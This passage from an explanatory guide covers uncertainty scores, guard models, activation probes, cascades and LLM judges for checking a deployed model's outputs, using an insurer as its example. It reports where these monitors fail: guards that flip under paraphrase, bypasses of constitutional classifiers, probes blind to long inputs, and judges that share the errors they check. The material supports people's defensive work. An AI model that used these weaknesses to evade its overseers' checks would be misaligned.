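The additional levels usually did not improve ranking. The regression on paraphrases beat stated confidence in 9 of 25 pairings, and the one on narrower questions in only 4. Most gains were for models with accuracy below about 85%. For models above 90%, ranking got worse on average. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking score on questions about a passage fell from 0.976 to 0.772 with the narrower questions, but only to 0.961 with paraphrases. The narrower questions do, however, let a clerk see which of them lowered a score.

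Querying the model ten times for each of the insurer's 10,000 daily letters would take 100,000 calls a day. If the model is already accurate, the insurer would pay ten times as much mainly for finer control over the threshold. Sun and colleagues recommend log-probabilities where the supplier provides them, stated confidence for strong models, and ten queries for weak models or when an operator needs fine control.

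These recommendations are based on yes/no problems in English, with yes the right answer in 62–66% of cases, whereas the insurer has many categories, some of them rare. The researchers could test log-probabilities on only two models and did not test semantic entropy. Their coverage figures are also optimistic, because they picked each threshold on the same cases they used to measure coverage. The pairings share models and datasets, so the accuracy limits of 85% and 90% describe this sample, and an operator should not treat them as rules.

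### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers works for categories, but not for sentences. If the insurer asks when the damage happened, "3 May", "on the third of May" and "It happened on May 3rd" are three different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies between answers. Farquhar and colleagues computed it in three steps.

1. They drew ten answers at a sampling temperature of 1. They drew another at a temperature of 0.1 and used it as the answer to be judged.
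2. They grouped the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, and another language model, GPT-3.5, decided whether this was so.
3. They added up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescaled the sums to total 1, and computed

SE = −Σ_c P(c) · ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of meaning c. Without token probabilities, P(c) is the share of answers that have that meaning. If the ten answers about the damage fall into groups of six, three and one, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

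| Meaning | Answers | P | −P · ln P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| 5 May | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 3 June | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.898 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant 3 May, and 2.30 if all ten meant different things. Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. Six answers for 3 May and four for four other dates would give 1.23, although the agreement would still be 0.6. Low entropy means high confidence, so the control layer delivers answers whose entropy is below its threshold.

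The grouping can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the exact date a television service started and others gave only the year. All were correct, but the method put them in different groups and flagged the answer as doubtful. Whether "early May" and "3 May" should count as the same answer depends on what the insurer needs the date for.

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues reported that semantic entropy clearly outperformed earlier methods. They tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, without giving the models any source text. They measured AUROC, here the chance that a random right answer gets a better score than a random wrong one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy (which ignores meaning) and 0.687 for a regression trained on the models' activations.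 The version of semantic entropy that only counts answers did about as well as the one that uses token probabilities, so operators with text-only access can use it.

For longer texts, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and averaged the entropies across its questions. This method flagged false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true, but it takes many model calls per paragraph.

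*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several later variants of semantic entropy, including Kernel Language Entropy and Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy. It rates their computing needs as medium, and those of stated confidence as low to medium. Santilli and colleagues warn that the version of semantic entropy that uses token probabilities may share the bias of those probabilities towards short answers.

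Mbacke and colleagues found that the best method depends on the type of question. With GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice science questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.895, while the best of three semantic scores had 0.653. On short factual questions with free answers, the best semantic score had 0.769 and stated confidence had 0.632. Sorting letters into a fixed list of categories is more like the multiple-choice test, so the insurer should probably start with stated confidence there and consider semantic entropy for questions such as the date of the damage.

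### Training a small model to predict errors

No single score is best in every setting, so it may help to combine several. An operator needs labelled cases to test any score. Mbacke and colleagues use some of those cases to train a correctness predictor, a small model that estimates how likely an answer is to be right.

The researchers split the labelled questions into a training set and a reference set. For each training question, they compute the available confidence scores and use an encoder to find the 20 most similar questions in the reference set. They record each neighbour's similarity and whether the language model answered it correctly, then add the average and standard deviation of both, which gives 44 numbers in addition to the confidence scores. They train a logistic regression and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict from all of these whether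 an answer is correct, and keep whichever ranks answers better.

For the insurer, the neighbours would be past letters that clerks have checked. If the model missorted 12 of the 20 letters most similar to the new one, the predictor can give a lower confidence score even when the model's own score is 0.95.

Mbacke and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-4.1 on four sets of questions. For the largest, the AUROC was as follows.

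| Questions | Stated confidence | Best semantic score | Predictor, 1 response | Predictor, 21 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, multiple choice | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.747 | 0.770 |
| Google searches, free answer | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
| Science, multiple choice | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
| Short facts, free answer | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.667 | 0.782 |

With 21 responses per question, the predictor beat both stated confidence and the semantic scores in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and question set, and fell short by 0.004 in the other. Its average gain over stated confidence was 0.072. With a single response, it used only the stated confidence and the neighbours, and the average gain was 0.015. Most of the improvement therefore came from the twenty additional responses, and little came from the neighbours.

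The predictor's output was also closer to a real probability. On the short factual questions, the average gap between GPT-4.1's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.325, and the predictor reduced this to 0.040. Temperature scaling of stated confidence produced a smaller gap than the predictor in five of the twelve pairings and an equal gap in another. It is the better first option for an insurer that only needs more accurate numbers, though it will not improve the ranking.

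Each predictor works for the kind of question it was trained on. The four sets held about 4,300 to 10,000 questions each, far more than many operators will have labelled. A predictor trained on another task may be useless. Althoubi trained a combination of six signals on one set of mathematics problems and found no gain on other benchmarks. Farquhar and colleagues found that a regression on activations also got worse when its training questions differed from the test questions.

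### Wrong answers that do not vary

Suppose some customers write "please stop the payment" because they were charged twice, and the insurer's model files all their letters as cancellations. Ten samples all produce "cancellation", and so do ten paraphrases of the instruction. Agreement is 1 and semantic entropy is 0, the best possible values, although every answer is wrong.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error. They drew 15 samples per question and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Semantic entropy separated other errors from right answers well, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across four models and two sets of questions. For self-consistent errors, the AUROCs were between 0.36 and 0.54, and random guessing would give 0.5.

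Some of these values are below 0.5 because a self-consistent error has the lowest possible entropy, which a right answer can match but not beat. If 80% of right answers are unanimous and match it, and the other 20% show some disagreement and so have higher entropy, the AUROC is 0.40, because each tie counts as half. The control layer would then rate these errors as more reliable than an average right answer.

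Self-consistent errors were also hard to detect with other scores. The AUROC was 0.46–0.63 for token probabilities and 0.53–0.75 for P(True), and even classifiers trained on the model's activations did worse on these errors than on others. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They excluded self-consistent errors from this aim and stated that semantic entropy does not help with errors a model has learned from its training data.

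*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) sets out when agreement can be trusted. Suppose a model's wrong answers are spread out, so that the most common one has at most 1/L of the total probability of being wrong. Then no wrong answer can have an agreement above 1/L, apart from chance variation in a small sample. With L = 2, an answer with more than 50% agreement must be right. With L = 1, all the errors are the same and no level of agreement is enough. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median estimate of L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. At these medians, agreement would have to exceed 67–75%, and the half of cases with lower L would require more.

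#### How common they are

Tan and colleagues compared nine sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples. Checking whether samples agree is therefore less useful for the larger models, even though they make fewer errors overall. For example, if a weak model makes 1,000 errors and a stronger one makes 400, and each makes 300 self-consistent errors, checking agreement could reveal up to 700 of the weak model's errors but only 100 of the stronger model's.

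Ding measured the problem with 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course drew from three versions of GPT-4.1. On graduate-level science questions, the largest version reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong, or about 37% of all its cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate and less consistent. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the share of wrong answers at high agreement to 28%.

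The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so the 48% is approximate. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions, recording the versions, and again found that the larger model gave more consistent answers than the smaller one but was no more accurate. A small exploratory check found similar overconfidence in Claude models, including Opus 4.7. The questions were very hard, so an insurer should not expect a figure close to 48% on letters.

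On easier questions, errors are rarer but can be just as consistent. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports sampling models five times on each question of the American law-school admission test. GPT-5 got 75 of 77 questions right and gave the same answer all five times on 75. The leading models repeated their errors in all five samples. If GPT-5's two errors followed this pattern, its samples disagreed only on two questions that it got right by majority vote, and a reviewer who checked only those two would have found no errors. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, the leading models were unanimous 89–95% of the time and small models only 35–45%.

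Reasoning appears to be one cause of matching wrong answers. When Althoubi switched on the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match rose in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.609 to 0.744. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so there were far fewer problems that they mostly got wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out for majority voting, but disagreement becomes a less reliable way for an operator to find the remaining errors, because those errors are more likely to match.

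Althoubi tried weighting each vote by a confidence score in 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

#### Evidence from outside the model

Labelled neighbours could help catch self-consistent errors, since they do not depend on how often the model repeats an answer. Once clerks have corrected enough "please stop the payment" letters, a correctness predictor can learn to give "cancellation" a lower confidence score for similar letters. But Mbacke and colleagues did not report separate results for these errors, and the small gain from neighbours alone gives little reason to expect neighbours to catch most of them.

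A second model can also provide evidence for a confidence score. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. On multiple-choice questions, however, the later paper *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

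The 9.6% and the 87% measure different things. Tan and colleagues took the questions one model got wrong and counted how often the second model made the same error, so each question the second model got right lowered their figure. The Colombian figure covers only models that were wrong. A second model can catch many errors if it is often right where the first is wrong, but when both are wrong, they may well agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no measure of agreement can detect those errors.

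Adding a second model from another supplier doubles the insurer's calls, but that is still far fewer than ten queries per letter. The insurer should use its own labelled letters to measure how often the second model disagrees with the first when the first is wrong, and how often it disagrees when the first is right.

The insurer should also check the labels. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that on 134 of 1,500 questions about images, every usable answer from three models was the same and differed from the official one. Some of these may be shared errors, since two models that were both wrong chose the same option in 64–74% of cases. Others may be mistakes in the answer key. When two models agree on "complaint" and the clerk's label is "claim", a second clerk should look at the letter before the insurer counts "complaint" as an error.

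## How are outputs checked before anyone uses them?

An output check looks for particular faults in an answer, whereas a confidence score estimates whether the answer is right. Suppose the insurer also has its model draft replies to customers. A draft names the customer, quotes a claim number, promises an amount by a certain date and cites a clause of the policy. Any of these can be wrong, and the draft can also be rude or reveal another customer's details. Checks range in cost from a few lines of code to a second language model, which may cost as much to run as the first.

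### Formats, rules and lookups

A format check applies a schema to the output and returns a pass or the name of the field that failed. The insurer might require a claim number of two letters and eight digits, and an amount with two decimal places. The check takes less than a millisecond and needs no labelled cases. But like an input schema, it passes wrong values that have the right form.

Rules compare values with each other. For example, the items in a payment must add up to the total. A lookup compares a value with a trusted record, such as the claims database, to check whether the claim number exists and belongs to this customer. One query usually takes a few milliseconds and catches an invented number that looks normal. Both miss any fault that nobody wrote a check for.

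*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) gives a good reason to use code, rather than a language model, wherever a fault has a precise definition. It studied models that explain whether a piece of code has a security flaw. The researchers planted errors in the explanations and compared two audits. One used a language model at all eight stages, and the other, called VERA, used deterministic checks at some of them. VERA did as well or better at finding the planted errors and raised almost no false alarms about other stages. The language model tended to miss gaps surrounded by fluent text, and it also reported faults in clean records. Planted errors may suit fixed rules better than the errors that models make unprompted.

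Suppose a draft cites a clause that the insurer replaced last year. A check that the clause is real will pass it, because the clause did exist. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) compares a language-model reviewer with a lookup in a register that links old clauses to their replacements. The lookup finds every link in the register and no others, so its results depend on the state of the register, which the study also varies. The study scores each method by its discrimination, the share of planted faults it catches minus the share of matching correct answers it flags. A reviewer that flags 80% of the faulty answers and 70% of the correct ones therefore scores only 10 points.

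### Comparing an answer with its source

Many sentences in a draft paraphrase a document, so a lookup can't match them. A source check gives a language model the answer and the documents that should support it. The model typically labels each claim in the answer "supported", "contradicted" or "not mentioned". Most of the computation goes into reading the documents, since a two-sentence reply may be based on a 20-page policy.

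Leaving the source documents out of the judge model's input saves money but loses much of the benefit. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad answers caught and the share of good answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Without the source document, three tiers of judge model scored 0.575, 0.565 and 0.587, so paying for a stronger judge hardly helped. Every judge given the document scored at least 0.775.

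In another comparison from the same study, judges without the source caught between 69% and 75% of the errors. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, were only about 0.2. These figures imply that roughly one flag in nine was right. Giving judges the source raised F1 to between 0.336 and 0.476, which would still give a clerk many false alarms or leave many errors unflagged. The results also depend on what else the judge sees. In one test, removing the question raised the balanced accuracy of a judge without documents from 0.645 to 0.790, although the researchers had predicted a fall.

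A source check can't find an error in the source. It will pass a faithful summary of last year's policy, so the insurer also needs the lookup.

### Guard models

A guard model checks for content that breaks set rules, such as threats, sexual content or help with a crime. It reads the user's request, or the request together with the answer, and returns a verdict and often the category of violation. Open guard models include Meta's Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. Because guard models look for forbidden content, they will pass a polite reply that promises the wrong amount.

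Most of these guards are language models that end by writing one token, "safe" or "unsafe". The control layer turns this into a risk score by reading the logits of the two tokens before the guard picks one:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_unsafe − z_safe)))

The risk score is the probability of "unsafe" divided by the combined probability of the two verdicts. If the logits are 1 for "unsafe" and 3 for "safe", the risk is 0.12. If they are 2.8 and 3, the risk is 0.45. The guard's most likely verdict is "safe" in both cases, so an operator who sees only the verdict is in effect using a threshold of 0.5. With the score, the operator can set a lower threshold that stops the second answer but still delivers the first.

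#### Guards that reason first

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares a 3-billion-parameter guard of this kind with ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard that gives a score in a single pass. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When Na held false positives to 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches.

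For example, a guard might give a score of exactly 1 to 80% of harmful answers and 8% of harmless ones, and 0 to all the rest. No threshold would then stop just 1% of the harmless answers. The operator could stop a random one in eight of the answers that score 1, but this would reduce recall from 80% to 10% as well as false positives from 8% to 1%.

The reasoning guard took about 10 seconds per verdict, and ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds on the same kind of hardware. On a benchmark of harmful answers, their F1 scores were almost equal, at 76.6 and 77.3 out of 100. The reasoning guard did better on harmful requests, with 78.7 against 75.9, mostly because of two sets of images. Its written reasoning seems to have had little influence on the verdict, since regenerating it changed only 2.5% of verdicts on text. Na, who built ResponseGuard, tested only one reasoning guard on one family of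 benchmarks, so other reasoning guards may give more useful scores. An operator can check whether a guard's scores are useful by plotting them for a few hundred cases before choosing a threshold.

#### Confident mistakes

Single-pass guards can also be overconfident. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) counted how often each of 13 guards was wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, which ranked unsafe cases best on average, made substantially more of these errors than LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model.

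They also report the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the guard gave to the correct label. A wrong verdict scores 0.9 at 60% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. LLaDA-Guard averaged 0.33, the largest Qwen3Guard and WildGuard both 0.48, and Llama Guard 4 1.69. Llama Guard 4's average squared error was unremarkable, so its high figure probably comes from a limited number of near-certain mistakes. A stricter threshold catches few of these mistakes, because a harmful answer with a risk score of 0.001 falls below almost any threshold.

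Unlike the others, LLaDA-Guard estimates the log-probability of the text given the label "safe" and given the label "unsafe", and uses the difference as its score. By default it uses three random selections of hidden words for each label, so it needs more computation than a guard that predicts one token.

#### Wording and context

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found that a guard's safety score depends on an answer's wording as well as its meaning, though only the meaning should matter. They compared refusals on a scale where a higher score means safer. With one guard, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, below the cutoff of 0.5. The second refusal may have scored lower because it contains the word "unsafe".

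Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model paraphrase answers, then counted how often a guard gave at least one paraphrase the opposite label from the original answer. Across six guards, this happened to fewer than 1% of the answers first scored as confidently safe, but to between 36% and 75% of those first scored as confidently unsafe. Several of the percentages for the unsafe group are round numbers, such as 50.00 and 75.00, which suggests that the group contained few answers. Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to score paraphrases alike, which reduced the variation between paraphrases by about 58%. An operator that runs its own guard could do the same without changing the frozen model. The improvement was not fully maintained in unfamiliar styles such as legal language or pirate talk, where the larger Llama Guard and Granite Guardian models changed their label on confidently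 safe answers more often after the training than before.

A guard's verdict on an answer can also depend on the request. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe answers first with safe requests and then with unsafe ones, and asked each guard to judge only the answer. With unsafe requests, the share of answers labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate instructions for judging requests and answers. A guard with this weakness might flag the insurer's polite replies to abusive letters.

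When checking requests, guard models commonly flag harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a mosquito. In one set of these questions, WildGuard allowed 77% and the smaller Granite Guardian model only 28%. At a threshold of 0.5, the largest ShieldGemma model allowed 98% but was also poor at catching unsafe text. Operators should test a guard on their own harmless and unsafe cases, especially since a threshold may not work as well on new data.

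### Activation probes

A guard model has to process text that the frozen model has already processed. An activation probe avoids most of this work by using the frozen model's own internal numbers. In its simplest form it is a logistic regression on the activations x at one token:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Labelled examples determine the weights w and the constant b. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

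An operator that rents its model depends on the supplier for a probe, and two suppliers have published results from their own systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It compares a simple probe, which averages its score over all tokens, with an improved one that uses the highest-scoring short stretch of text, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a guard.

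| Test | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests, flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short harmful requests, missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long inputs, missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful, missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The researchers trained both probes without very long inputs. The simple probe looked usable on short requests but failed almost completely on long ones, so an operator that tested only short requests would not have noticed the failure. The improved probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash on the researchers' overall measure at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. All the methods let some known bypasses through. The researchers studied only checks on requests and left checks on answers to future work.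 Google has since used this work to deploy probes in Gemini.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on answers as the model wrote them. With thresholds set so that each check refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, their best probe was almost as hard to bypass as a guard built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap check screens everything and a costly check sees only what the cheap one passes on. If N requests arrive, the first check costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share q, then

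total cost = N × (c₁ + q × c₂)

Suppose the insurer has 10,000 requests, the costly check costs 1 cent each, and the cheap check passes on 5%, or 500 requests.

| First check | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the costly check sees everything | – | $100 | $100 |
| A guard at a third of the price | $33 | $5 | $38 |
| A guard at a hundredth of the price | $1 | $5 | $6 |
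| A probe with almost no added cost | about $0 | $5 | about $5 |

The price of the first check matters most because it runs on every request. With a first check at a third of the price, passing on 2% of requests instead of 5% would save only another $3.

A cascade can't catch bad requests that its first check misses. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 requests are bad. If the first check flags nine of them and the second catches 90% of the bad requests it sees, the cascade catches about eight. The second check would have caught nine if it had run on every request. But in the cascade it sees only 491 harmless requests instead of 9,990, so if it wrongly stops 1% of harmless requests, it will stop about 5 instead of 100. The real number will probably be higher, because the first check passes on only the harmless requests that look suspicious.

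#### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are guards trained on artificial examples of allowed and forbidden content, mainly to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs. The last column gives the number of serious bypasses their testers found in each.

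| Design | Compute, relative to the first row | Refusals in real traffic | Serious bypasses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One guard that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and guard combined | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

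Anthropic tested the last design on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges on for further checking, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added compute at about 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's 0.05% refusal rate with the first paper's figure of 0.38%. The difference is smaller in their own tests, where the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073% and the two middle designs had lower rates than the final one. The main improvement was a reduction in compute. The bypass counts are too small to rank the last three designs reliably.

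In the final design, the second stage adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the guard's. This worked better than combining two guards because the probe's and guard's scores were less correlated than two guards' scores were.

#### Passing on the doubtful cases

Anthropic's probe forwards every exchange that scores above a threshold. Kramár and colleagues' cascade has two thresholds. It allows requests that score below the lower one, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it sent about 8% of requests to Gemini, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. A cascade that cost roughly one fiftieth as much as Gemini, presumably because it sent far fewer requests, also did better than Gemini alone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports similar gains from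 sending a probe's least certain cases to a language model, even when that model alone did worse than the probe. For video, *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) screens everything with a probe and short captions, and uses step-by-step reasoning only for unclear clips.

With two thresholds, no later check corrects the first check's confident mistakes, whether it wrongly accepts an output or wrongly rejects one. This arrangement therefore needs a first check that is rarely confidently wrong.

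### A second language model as judge

A judge model takes a request, the answer and written criteria, and returns a grade or verdict, usually with reasons. The insurer could use one to check whether a draft answers the customer's question and keeps a suitable tone, which no rule or lookup can determine. Kramár and colleagues note that using a model of similar ability to monitor every exchange may double the cost.

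*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found two common mistakes in leading models used as judges. Some accepted a partial answer as complete, and others added requirements that were not in the criteria. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was particularly strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory. An operator that changes its judge may therefore make its checks more lenient or stricter without changing a threshold.

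#### Why judges repeat the main model's errors

A judge has usually been trained on much the same text as the model it checks, and sometimes on the same examples of good answers. If that material contains a false claim, the main model may repeat it and the judge may mark it correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so using a strong judge from another supplier removes only part of the problem.

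Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and concluded that the ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for n equally correlated measurements, with correlation ρ, gives the same result:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

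At the same correlation, even a hundred judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones, because the formula's result can never exceed 1/ρ. Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring the shared errors on a small set of trusted examples and using the results to choose a voting method.

Some evidence suggests that a second judge could catch many of the first judge's errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* examined the errors of three leading judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found an average overlap of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. This doesn't prove that the judges err independently, though. If two judges each erred independently on 15% of cases, both would be wrong on about 8% of the cases that either got wrong.

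Asking the same judge several times is a weaker safeguard. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives each wrong answer its own fixed chance of being accepted by a judge. Suppose a judge always accepts 20% of the main model's wrong answers and accepts each of the others 10% of the time. One check lets through 28% of the wrong answers. Three checks in a row would let through about 2% if they were independent, but here they let through just over 20%, because the judge accepts the same 20% every time.

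Cascades, which pass cases from a cheap judge to a more expensive one, can disappoint when both judges make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared cheap models built only to give verdicts with general language models. The language models repeated nearly all of one cheap model's confident errors, even when set to reason at length, and passing cases up to them brought only small gains.

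The insurer should therefore test a judge on real errors from the insurer's own model, because a judge that catches invented errors may still accept real ones. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, mixes wrong answers from several models and hides which model wrote each one, and the insurer can copy this design. Some models' errors may be more convincing to judges in general, so the comparison should allow for that. If the judge still accepts a larger share of errors from the insurer's model than from the others, the insurer has a reason to choose a different judge.

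### Finished answers and streamed answers

It is simplest to check an answer once it is complete, when the full context is available and nobody has read any of it yet. This suits the insurer's drafts because a customer won't notice a one-second delay in a letter. Outputs that go to other software, such as payment orders, also need a complete check before anything acts on them.

A chatbot usually streams its answer, showing words as the model writes them. A streaming check runs every few tokens or after every sentence and stops the answer when the risk reaches the threshold. Checking only the finished answer would mean either leaving the user with an empty screen until the end or showing any harmful text before the check could stop it.

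Each extra check gives a harmless answer another chance to be stopped, so streaming systems often smooth the score. Anthropic's probe uses a moving average, which combines the newest token score s with the previous average m:

new m = α × s + (1 − α) × m

With α = 0.5 and a starting average of 0, a single token that scores 8 among tokens that score 0 raises the average to 4, and it then falls to 2 and 1. Three such tokens in a row raise it to 4, 6 and 7. A threshold of 5 therefore lets the single spike through and stops the longer passage, but one token late.

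In Na's tests, ResponseGuard checked each answer after every sentence. It interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, usually near the beginning, and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. At these rates, if 10 of 10,000 answers were harmful, it would stop nine or ten of them along with about 2,850 harmless ones. Na chose this threshold to stop harmful answers early and recommends a stricter limit on false positives in normal use, which would let more harmful text through. Checks during streaming don't have to stop many answers. Anthropic's system has a refusal rate of 0.05%, although it looks for a much narrower and rarer kind of content.

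An operator can also hold back each sentence until a fast guard has checked it. The user would hardly notice a delay of 68 milliseconds per check.

### After a flag

The right response depends on which check raised the flag and on who is waiting for the answer. The operator can retry, defer, fall back or block, as with the sorted letters, but a written answer allows some further actions:

- Repair the output, for instance by blacking out another customer's name or deleting an unsupported sentence.
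- Run a costlier check.
- Stop the answer partway if it is streaming.
- Deliver it with a warning.
- Deliver it and record the flag, which suits a new check whose false-positive rate is still unknown.

Retrying works well for format errors, especially if the retry prompt identifies the field that failed, but it is risky when a judge decides whether to accept the answer. Suppose the model always gets a certain question wrong, and the judge has an independent 30% chance of accepting each wrong answer. If the system allows three attempts instead of one, the chance that it delivers a wrong answer rises from 30% to 66%. The insurer should limit retries and log them.

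Repairing a text can change its meaning. Lek and colleagues used LLaDA-Guard to find the words that made a request look unsafe and replace them until another guard accepted the result. This worked for 99% of the requests in one collection but only 17% in another. In their example, a request about the best ways to end the world became a harmless one about understanding the concept of the universe, which is not what the user asked. If the insurer's system rewrites a sentence in a draft, it should run the lookups and source checks again before sending the letter.

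## Does a score of 90 per cent mean the model is right nine times in ten?

Most confidence scores and guard model outputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and people tend to read them as probabilities. That is safe only if the score is well calibrated, meaning that it matches the observed share of right answers. The insurer's score is not well calibrated, since the letters in its middle band had a mean score of 0.97 but an accuracy of 90%.

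Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

The model should correctly sort nine in ten of the letters it scores at 0.9. This applies to groups of letters, because the model sorts any single letter either correctly or incorrectly. For a risk score, 0.9 should mean that nine in ten such cases break a rule.

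### Calibration and ranking quality

Calibration is separate from ranking quality, which is how well a score puts right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numerical values. The insurer's model sorts 9,200 of 10,000 letters correctly. If the control layer gave every letter a score of 0.92, the score would be perfectly calibrated, because the model sorts 92% of the letters correctly. But the score would be useless for choosing which letters to send to clerks, because any threshold would send all 10,000 or none.

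If every correctly sorted letter scored 0.6 and every wrongly sorted one 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 would accept all 9,200 right answers and none of the wrong ones. The score would still be badly miscalibrated, because answers scored 0.6 would always be right and answers scored 0.4 would always be wrong.

Real scores fall between these extremes, and good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that scores from several families of language models separated right answers from wrong ones well but were poorly calibrated. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reports a persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration among the methods it compared on large reasoning models.

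### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the cases into bins by score, takes the gap between mean score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − mean score_m|

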